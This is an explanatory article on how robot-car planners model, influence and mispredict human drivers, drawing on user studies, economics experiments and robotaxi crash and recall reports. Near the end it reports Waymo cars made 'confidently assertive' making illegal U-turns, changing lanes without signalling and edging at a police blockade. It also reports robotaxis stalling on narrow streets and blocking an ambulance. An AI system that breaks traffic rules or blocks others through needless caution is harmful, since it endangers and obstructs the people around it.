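Sadigh and colleagues tested their 2016 planner on ten people who had held a licence for at least two years. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above. The robot car's three tasks were to slow the driver down, to move the driver to the left or right, and to get the driver to go first at an intersection. In the control condition, its reward covered only its own driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a term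 for the effect they wanted, such as a penalty on the square of the human driver's speed.

All three effects appeared and were statistically significant. Drivers slowed when the robot car merged in front of them, while in the control condition they kept accelerating. When the robot car blocked two lanes, they moved to the side its reward favoured. At the intersection, more of them went first.

The researchers also simulated a driver who behaved exactly as the planner's model predicted. The participants' speeds and positions shifted in the same direction as the simulated driver's, but did not match them. Sadigh and colleagues accept that real people don't act exactly as the model predicts, and that not all drivers act alike.

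The study is good evidence that a planner with a rough model of people can influence them, but weaker evidence that people work out a best response. A driver who brakes whenever a car appears close in front would also have slowed down in the first task, without considering the robot car's plan. To support the game model specifically, the planner's predictions would have to match what people did more closely than a simpler rule's predictions.

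*Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the longer version of this work, adds a way for the robot car to find out what sort of driver it has met. The car nudges towards the next lane, or inches into an intersection, and watches how the other driver reacts. A user study suggested that this probing identifies a driver's state more accurately than passive observation. However, the planner represents a distracted driver as one who puts less weight on avoiding collisions, whereas someone reading a message wants to avoid a crash as much as anyone else but hasn't seen the car.

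### Checking a learned reward function against real lane changes

The planner's predictions depend on H, the reward function it learns from recorded driving. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt the model of Sadigh and colleagues and compared it with natural driving. They used recordings rather than live drivers for this step because an unproven planner could be dangerous in a real car, and people may drive differently in a simulator.

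Researchers extracted 5,581 single lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways. They learned a separate set of weights from each one, then placed the resulting model driver where the person had started. The model driver knew in advance where every neighbouring car would go, just as a perfect follower knows where the robot car will go, so the test favoured the model.

For 2,302 lane changes, the learning procedure failed to find any weights. In most of these cases it seems to have been heading for a driver who enjoys departing from their own preferred speed. The other 3,279 model drivers behaved as follows:

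| What the model driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another car | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another car | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

If the failed fits also count against the model, it reproduced only 24% of the recorded manoeuvres.

Siebinga and colleagues distinguish tactical behaviour, the choice of manoeuvre, from operational behaviour, its timing and safety margins. The model failed at both levels. When it changed lanes, it did so later than people do. Time to collision, one measure of this, is how long two cars would take to hit each other if both held their speed. At the moment of the lane change, the average inverse time to collision was 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the model, which correspond to about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. Model drivers that stayed in lane mostly tailgated, whereas people drift back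 and forth around a preferred distance from the car ahead.

Many of the collisions occurred because fitting the model to a careful driver gave the collision penalty too low a weight. The penalty depends only on distance. A person who moves into a busy left lane passes close to the cars there, and the model can reproduce this only if the penalty has a low weight. The same low weight then applies to the slow truck ahead. Moving closer to the cars on the left still incurs a small penalty, so the model driver stays in its lane and runs into the truck. Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing distance with measures that human-factors research has found to matter to drivers, such as time to collision.

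The result is less damning than it looks because the model driver planned only five video frames, or a fifth of a second, ahead. In that time, a car at the average recorded speed travels about 6 metres, while the benefit of overtaking a truck appears only over a much longer period. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave longer horizons to future work. They doubt that more recordings per driver would help much, because they attribute the errors to the features the designers chose.

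If the model predicts that drivers close gaps more aggressively than they do, the robot car will be too cautious. If it predicts that a driver will stay in lane and the driver moves over, the robot car may accelerate into the space the driver is entering.

Siebinga and colleagues ask developers to validate a driver model in three steps before relying on it:

1. Choose natural recordings of the kind of situation the planner is meant for, preferably made without the drivers' knowledge.
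2. Check whether the model chooses the same manoeuvre as the person.
3. For each manoeuvre separately, compare the model's timing and safety margins with people's.

The second step is needed because average error can be misleading. A predicted path that clips the car in the next lane may lie less than a metre from the path the person drove, so it would score well on average distance. They also want designers to state how large an error their planner can tolerate. A cautious planner may work safely with a poor model, but other engineers who reuse that model need to know how poor it is.

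### Two people merging with each other

The robot car in these planners influences a human driver and predicts the driver's response. When two people merge, each influences the other and predicts the other's response. *A human factors approach* tests one driver at a time and can't capture this mutual influence, so Siebinga turned to a coupled simulator, in which two participants drive in the same scene.

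*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) describes an experiment with nine pairs of drivers, whose average age was 25. Each pair approached a point where two roads merged into one. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer, and neither road had priority. They sat in the same room but could not see each other, so they could communicate only through the motion of their cars. The researchers asked them to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision. In each of the 11 starting conditions, the cars would collide if both drivers kept their initial speed. Each pair repeated every condition ten times, for a total of 990 merges.

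Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, offer an account of these merges with no equilibrium and no leader. They object that game models treat drivers as rational and leave out communication. In their account, each driver does the following:

1. The driver plans a path that balances comfort and speed.
2. The car's position, speed and acceleration reveal this plan to the other driver, who perceives speed imperfectly.
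3. From that motion, the other driver forms a belief, which is a range of likely positions for the first car at each future moment. The range is wider if the first car has behaved inconsistently.
4. Each driver compares their own plan with their belief about the other car. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap.
5. If the risk exceeds the driver's upper threshold, the driver changes plan to bring it back down. If it stays below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving.

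Traffic customs shift the thresholds. In ordinary car following, for example, the driver behind has more incentive to act.

In an invented example, a driver expects to reach the merge point 6 metres ahead of another car, measured between the cars' centres, and the cars overlap if that distance is under 4.5 metres. If the other car has driven steadily, the driver's uncertainty might have a standard deviation of 2 metres, which makes the risk 23%. If it has been speeding up and slowing down, the standard deviation might be 5 metres and the risk 36%. A driver with a threshold of 30% carries on in the first case and replans in the second. Speeding up enough to arrive 7 metres ahead lowers the risk to just under 30%, so the driver accepts this plan without looking for a better one.

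Suppose the other driver sees the same 36% risk but has a threshold of 50%. That driver never needs to act. An observer might call that driver the leader because the first driver did all the adjusting, but the driver who adjusted goes through first. Under this account, who adapts doesn't determine who passes first, whereas the max-min game ties the two together.

The model matches several features of the human merges. People chose an acceleration, held it for a while, then changed it, rather than adjusting their speed continuously, as a driver would if they acted only when a threshold was crossed. The model also reproduced differences between individuals, such as a pair in which the driver on the left usually braked and the one on the right hardly did anything. Siebinga and colleagues report that it also accounts for safety margins and for who goes first. The simulated drivers crashed in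 29 of 990 trials and the people in 28.

The model fails to reproduce other features of human driving. In one condition, a simulated driver accelerated, then braked after the other driver had already started braking in response, and had to stop completely. People had similar misunderstandings but never came to a standstill. Differences in starting speed also had opposite effects on simulated and human drivers.

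A defender of game models could reply that the drivers in this account are not irrational, since they still optimise comfort and speed when they plan. They are more like players who stop searching once the risk is acceptable. A game in which changing plan carries a small penalty could also produce long periods of constant acceleration. Games can include communication too, as when the forced-merge planner infers a driver's role from the same motion that shapes beliefs in this account.

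Siebinga and colleagues fitted two thresholds for each of 18 drivers, 36 in all, and fitted the effect of customs to the same experiment. Reproducing the merges in that experiment is easier than predicting how a new driver will merge. The task may also favour a model without strategy, because participants had to keep their speed and avoid a crash, and gained nothing by getting ahead.

An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts by changing what the other driver stands to lose while keeping that driver's motion the same. Suppose some participants know that the other car's lane ends in 50 metres and others believe that it continues. If participants are playing a game, the two groups should respond differently, because the other driver's best choice depends on whether the lane ends. Under the threshold account, they should respond the same way, unless the end of the lane also changes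 where they expect the other car to go or who, by custom, should act.

### Followers who punish the leader

Economists have tested Stackelberg play on people more directly, in markets where the payoffs are known exactly. In *Stackelberg Beats Cournot*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2001) compared markets with a leader and a follower to markets where both firms choose at once. They ran each kind with changing partners and with fixed pairs. In the simultaneous markets, participants with changing partners settled on the equilibrium, and fixed pairs colluded to some extent. Play in the leader-follower markets departed considerably from the Stackelberg prediction.

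Followers often punished leaders who tried to exploit the first move. Given these responses, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the theory recommends. Huck, Müller and Normann attribute the departures from the theory to a dislike of earning less than the other player.

In a Stackelberg market, such punishment can be cheap for the follower. If the follower in the earlier example sells 1,500 units instead of its best response of 1,000, its profit falls by 250,000, from 1 million to 750,000, while the leader's falls by 1 million, from 2 million to 1 million. The follower then earns 250,000 less than the leader, instead of 1 million less.

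On the road, a driver who punishes the other car by colliding with it loses far more. In the merging table, the follower would give up 22 points to stop the robot car from going first. Suppose a driver loses α points for every point by which the other car does better. Yielding is then worth 2 − 2α, so this driver would prefer to crash only if α exceeded 11. But when the gap is wide, a little resentment is enough to change the driver's choice. In the earlier example, where squeezing past scores 1.5 for the driver and −5 for the robot car, the driver squeezes past if α is above 0.25. A planner that models only speed and comfort would predict that the same driver yields.

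Participants in these experiments chose quantities, had time to think, and risked some money, whereas drivers have a few seconds, don't see a payoff table, and may not realise that the other driver has exploited them. The experiments are still a useful warning because they rule out most of the usual explanations for a failed prediction. Even with clear information about the leader's move, followers did not reliably give the best response.

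### Influence that wears off

Planners in this field usually treat each merge as a new game. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the same person repeatedly meets the same robot car. The car played a Stackelberg game as leader, using the approach of Sadigh and colleagues, and was rewarded for slowing the human driver without a collision.

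Each participant had 36 encounters with the robot car, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove a simulator with a wheel and pedals. They first practised without the robot car until they reached expert scores, so that improving skill would not be mistaken for a change in attitude.

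The robot car slowed people down at first but lost much of this influence over repeated encounters. Online participants passed it significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. Simulator participants also got significantly further along the road by the end in all three settings. Sagheb and colleagues found that the online group learned to ignore the robot car, while the simulator group learned to anticipate it and keep clear.

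This result supports the claim by Peng and colleagues that influence based on Stackelberg games fades. The experiment may exaggerate how fast it fades in traffic, because the robot car's purpose was to delay people. Drivers have less reason to resist a car that needs one gap to leave a ramp, and they rarely meet the same car 36 times in a row.

Sagheb and colleagues propose a planner that predicts how its current behaviour will change the driver's later responses. They report that, in a driving study with 20 people, the planner kept its influence over drivers across repeated encounters better than existing methods did.

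A car that never gives way is a simpler test of commitment. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) analyses 50 New York drivers who met such a car at an intersection in virtual reality. The car matched the driver's speed so that both would arrive together. It typically crossed first, even when the human driver had right of way. People will therefore give up their priority to a car that keeps coming, but they may not see themselves as followers, since a driver in the threshold account would also brake as the risk rose.

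### Whether people take advantage of automated cars

The opposite problem arises if people learn that automated cars always give way. Drivers who know that these cars avoid risk and obey the rules may change their own driving. TRL, a British transport research organisation, raised this concern in a trial in which 60 people made ten simulated drives among automated cars.

The merging table shows how confident a driver must be that the robot car will yield before going is the better choice. If the robot car yields with probability r, the driver's average score is 24r − 20 for going and 2 − r for yielding, so going is better when r exceeds 0.88. If the driver's crash score is −200 instead of −20, r must exceed about 0.985. Drivers could well learn that r is higher than that if the robot car brakes whenever someone challenges it.

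Field evidence is consistent with this. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an automated car. Soni and colleagues attributed this to drivers exploiting the automated car's defensive style. Two other studies cited in the paper, one of them based on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, also found that people leave less distance behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one.

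However, drivers may follow an automated car closely because it brakes smoothly, without wanting to take the lead. Of these findings, the smaller accepted gaps are the most relevant to merging.

It is also hard to tell whether people respond to knowing that a car is automated or to the way it moves. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which drivers behaved differently behind an automated car only when they could recognise it as one, which suggests that knowing matters. It also describes a field experiment in which nine drivers followed an automated car that used either a human driver's speed profile or its own. This design can help separate the effect of knowing that the car is automated from the effect of how it moves.

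In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), 19 licensed drivers merged alongside an automated car without being told that software controlled it. This kept their opinions of automated cars from affecting the results, but it also meant the experiment couldn't test whether people would bully a car they recognised as automated.

People may notice that an automated car drives differently from a person. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) compared merging with an automated car and merging with another person in a simulator. One participant complained that the automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another mentioned abrupt changes of speed. Every driver who noticed a difference reported responding to it, and they split almost evenly between becoming bolder and becoming more careful. A planner designed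 for only one of these responses would therefore be wrong about roughly half of these drivers.

A car that replans often may also seem indecisive. In the threshold account, this makes the driver less certain where the car will be, so the driver perceives more risk and may brake or speed away.

A change in the mix of traffic can also be mistaken for a change in how people drive. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) uses a simulator experiment with 63 licensed drivers and four levels of automated-truck traffic to separate the two. As the number of automated trucks rises, drivers spend more time behind trucks and less behind cars, so their average following distance could change even if nobody treats an automated truck differently.

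### Danger, time and rare drivers

A participant who crashes in a simulator loses a few points or feels some embarrassment. Siebinga and colleagues note that abstract simulators also lack the sensation of movement and the sight of a car growing larger as it approaches. The coupled merging experiment gives some idea of the consequences, since people collided in 2.8% of trials. Every trial began on a collision course, which made the task harder than an ordinary merge, but no motorway could operate with a collision rate close to that. In the merging table, the threshold for going first depends mostly on how bad a crash is, so willingness to yield is one of the quantities a simulator is most likely to distort. Participants might be bolder than they would be on a road, or they might yield more readily because arriving late has no consequences for them either.

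Thirty-six encounters in one session can show how drivers start to adapt, but not where they end up. A commuter might meet robot cars every day for years, hear from friends how the cars behave, and then find that a software update has changed their behavior. A driver who learned in an afternoon to ignore the robot car might stop doing so after one frightening near miss.

Small studies provide little evidence about unusual drivers. If one driver in 100 would never yield to a robot car, a study of ten people has a 90% chance of including none of them, and a study of 50 has a 61% chance. The samples are also narrow, with an average age of about 25 both in the coupled simulator and among Sagheb and colleagues' in-person drivers. Inattention is even harder to sample, because participants have come to watch a screen and know that researchers are measuring their responses. Researchers can give them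 a distracting task, but then the researchers decide when the distraction happens and how long it lasts.

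## Crashes and recalls on public roads

Robot cars on public roads encounter drivers that simulator studies tend to miss, including those who are speeding or not paying attention. When a wrong prediction about one of these drivers ends in a crash, the company may publish an account of it. In the United States, a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect also files a recall report with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A robotaxi recall may be just a software update to cars the company already owns. The recall report is a first-hand account but not a neutral one, because the company writes it.

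Google, Zoox and Cruise have each described a crash in which their software made a wrong prediction about another driver.

### A bus that kept going

Google's crash happened on 14 February 2016 in Mountain View, California. According to *Scenes from the streets* (2016), by Google's self-driving car project (now Waymo), a test car had pulled over to the right-hand edge of a wide lane to prepare for a right turn. Sandbags near a storm drain blocked its path, so it stopped and let some vehicles pass. It then began to angle back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 miles per hour and hit the side of a bus passing at 15 miles per hour. The software had detected the bus but "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of it".

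Both vehicles moved forward, as two leaders do in the merging table. Google could only guess that the bus driver expected the car to stay put. The software had predicted from the car's position that the bus would yield. Li and colleagues' rules for intersections likewise give priority to the car that is further along.

The car's low speed can't have helped, because a bus driver who glanced at it would have had trouble telling whether the car was pulling out or still waiting. At 2 miles per hour, the car moved less than a metre in a second, while the bus covered nearly 7 metres.

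Google's test driver was watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. Human supervision is a poor safeguard when the supervisor shares the software's wrong prediction.

Engineers then ran the incident and thousands of variations on it through a simulator, and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In the merging table, this means lowering q, the probability that the other driver yields, for one class of vehicle. Lowering q from 95% to 85% would make the robot car wait, because going first is the better choice only when q is above about 92%. The change would not help when the driver of an ordinary car isn't paying attention.

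### A driver who stopped instead of pulling out

An empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, which Amazon owns, hit a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 after its software made the opposite mistake. Nobody was hurt. The car was approaching the robotaxi's lane from the side, and the software predicted that it would keep coming. According to Zoox's account, quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other car stopped, "fully yielding", and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi then braked hard but still hit the car, according to Carrier Management (2025).

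In the merging table, two drivers who both give way lose only time. Here they crashed because the robotaxi was moving fast, and giving way at speed has its own risks. Steering right would presumably have taken the robotaxi behind the other car if that car had kept moving, but the car stopped and the robotaxi steered towards it. Even when braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour needs 20 metres to stop. The earlier result that a planner loses at most 2 points by wrongly waiting therefore applies only if waiting leaves the robot car somewhere safe whatever the other driver does. Before choosing to swerve, a max-min follower would have had to consider that the other car might stop.

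In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blames an "inaccurately confident prediction". It says the problem occurs when a vehicle edges out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stops, while the robotaxi is travelling at more than 40 miles per hour. In its own summary of the recall, NHTSA calls the prediction "inaccurate" but doesn't mention confidence. The omission matters to engineers because a planner that gives a wrong prediction a 99% probability has almost no reason to prepare for the alternative, whereas it would still have a reason at 60%.

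A creeping car can easily make software overconfident, because each small movement forward looks like further evidence that the driver will pull out, even though drivers also creep forward to get a better view. The forced-merge planner's role estimate would have this weakness because it treats every observation as independent. Zoox did not explain why its own software was so confident. Its public accounts also differ somewhat on how the other car approached, since the company's website described it as "quickly approaching" the lane.

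Zoox suspended all driverless operations after the crash. By 10 April it had found in simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 miles per hour, and it resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds. It identified the root cause the next day and had updated every affected vehicle on public roads by 17 April. The recall, filed on 1 May, covered 270 vehicles.

### An oncoming car in the wrong lane

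In the third crash, the software was wrong about where another driver was going. On 3 June 2022 in San Francisco, a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was making an unprotected left turn (a turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise says that an oncoming vehicle was doing about 40 miles per hour in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. The software predicted that the oncoming vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard partway through its turn. The other driver instead left the right-turn lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Gizmodo reported that the crash injured two people.

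The lane suggested a right turn, but the speed was evidence against one, because the driver would have had to brake sharply first. Taking a corner with a 15-metre radius at 40 miles per hour would require a sideways acceleration of about 21 metres per second squared, more than twice what ordinary tyres can manage. A planner that weighed both lane and speed might have allowed for both paths, though there may have been no safe option left by then.

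The feature that braked, which Cruise calls the "reflexive planner", acted as a safety monitor, overriding the turn when it calculated that only hard braking would avoid a severe frontal collision. But it relied on the kind of prediction that a monitor is supposed to guard against, and the braking left the robot car in the path the driver actually took. Cruise defends braking as the less dangerous of two choices at that moment. The pursuit game behind Tian and colleagues' full monitor would have allowed for the driver either turning or going straight.

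Cruise responded by temporarily banning unprotected left turns and reducing the area where its cars operated. On 6 July it released new software, which it says would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. The recall covered 80 vehicles. NHTSA said the old software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or react too little to a sudden change of path (Euronews, 2022).

The police report quoted in Cruise's filing found the other driver most at fault, but a self-driving car still has to predict the behavior of drivers who break the rules.

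### Counting errors and identifying the planner

These accounts establish that the error happens outside the laboratory and that companies can change their software within days or weeks, but they are much less useful for estimating how often the error happens. Only Cruise gives a denominator, reporting one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Those turns aren't a random sample, because Cruise did the count after the crash and counted only crashes of that kind. Few of the turns can have involved a speeding driver in the wrong lane. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could be anywhere from one in about 22,000 to one in about 5 million.

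Crash records also omit wrong predictions when the other driver prevents the crash. Suppose one company's software wrongly expects a human driver to yield in one merge out of 100, and the driver brakes in time in 99% of those cases. Another company's software makes the same mistake once in 10,000 merges, but the driver never brakes in time. Both fleets crash once in 10,000 merges, although the first makes the mistake 100 times as often.

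The lack of many similar recalls doesn't show that the error is rare either. Recent filings have mostly concerned other faults. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars sometimes set off again while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* describes another recall, of 3,791 Waymo vehicles that could drive onto flooded roads. The Zoox recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) is closer to the subject, because the cars could cross a lane line and stop in front of oncoming traffic, where a driver might not notice or react. But the defect was the unnecessary line crossing rather than a prediction about that driver.

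None of the three companies says that its car was solving a Stackelberg game. A game model, a network trained on recorded traffic or a simple rule about who is in front could each have predicted that the bus would yield. Google's wording is the closest to a leader's reasoning, because it describes the bus as responding to the car. Zoox and Cruise describe only what the other vehicle was going to do, which fits a Stackelberg game no better than it fits a design that predicts first and plans afterwards.

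### Robotaxis that stop giving way

A few weeks before Google's crash, the company had given its cars the ability to hug the right-hand edge of a wide lane while waiting to turn right, as human drivers do, so that they wouldn't hold up the traffic behind them. That manoeuvre put the test car beside the sandbags, and it then had to merge back in front of the bus.

Waymo has since made a similar trade-off across its robotaxi fleet. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said in an interview for *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco's busy streets, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One regular passenger used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked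 car, but she now finds that the cars manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver.

In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley recalls that Waymos used to always let the other driver go first when both cars arrived at a four-way stop together. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to take its turn.

The older cars behaved like followers towards everyone, whatever their software was calculating. A driver who knew this could go first every time. After a software update changes the whole fleet, some drivers will still expect the old behaviour. Under the payoffs in the merging table, a driver no longer gains by counting on the updated car to yield if it goes first in one encounter out of five. The danger is smaller at a four-way stop than on a ramp, because both cars start from rest and can stop again almost at once.

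Bindley's other, less flattering examples include an illegal U-turn, a lane change without a signal, and a car that began accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its front end. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) says that Waymo confirmed these observations, but in Bindley's article Ludwick confirmed only the more assertive style and declined to discuss particular incidents of rule-breaking.

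Waymo also reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. That comparison covers the fleet's driving as a whole, so it can't show whether the newer style made the cars safer or more dangerous.

An assertive car still has to recognise people who will not let it through. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo met a rolling police blockade on a freeway near San Francisco, where officers were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that the robotaxi edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California regulators cited this incident, among others, when they banned Waymo from the state's freeways that month. Neither account establishes what the software predicted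 the officers would do.

### Robotaxis that block the road

Too much caution also causes problems, although the evidence for this is mostly complaints. *Driverless cars don't need to be in a crash* (Haddad, 2026), a letter to the Los Angeles Times, describes a neighbourhood of narrow streets where parked cars usually leave one passable lane. When two drivers meet, they use hand signals to decide who will back up or pull into a driveway. A robotaxi can't take part in this, and Haddad writes that Waymos stall, so the human driver has to turn round and take a longer route.

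This is a merging problem in which the driver who goes second loses more than in an ordinary merge. Two of the scale cars stood still indefinitely when both were followers, but on Haddad's street the human driver ends the standstill by giving up the road altogether. His letter reports one neighbourhood's experience, and he asks for data on how often such blockages happen.

Other stoppages are harder to connect with predictions about drivers. In March 2026, residents of Culver City, California, told FOX 11 that Waymos kept getting stuck on a right turn at one intersection, for reasons that remained unclear (*Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*). BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* describes a Waymo in Austin that blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, crept forward and stopped again before clearing the road. A car might hesitate like this because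 it can't predict what others will do, but a fault in its map or sensors could have the same effect.

Caution can also cause a collision. Zoox told NHTSA that one of its test cars "braked unnecessarily hard" for a cyclist alongside it in Las Vegas in April 2024. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of the car.

That incident reached the regulator because it involved a collision. In California, companies testing automated vehicles must report any collision that damages property, injures someone or kills someone, and the California DMV had received 915 such reports by 9 January 2026. A five-minute standoff between a robotaxi and a driver on a narrow street doesn't generate a collision report. An engineer who tuned a planner using collision reports alone would therefore see most of the harm from pushing in but very little of the harm from waiting.
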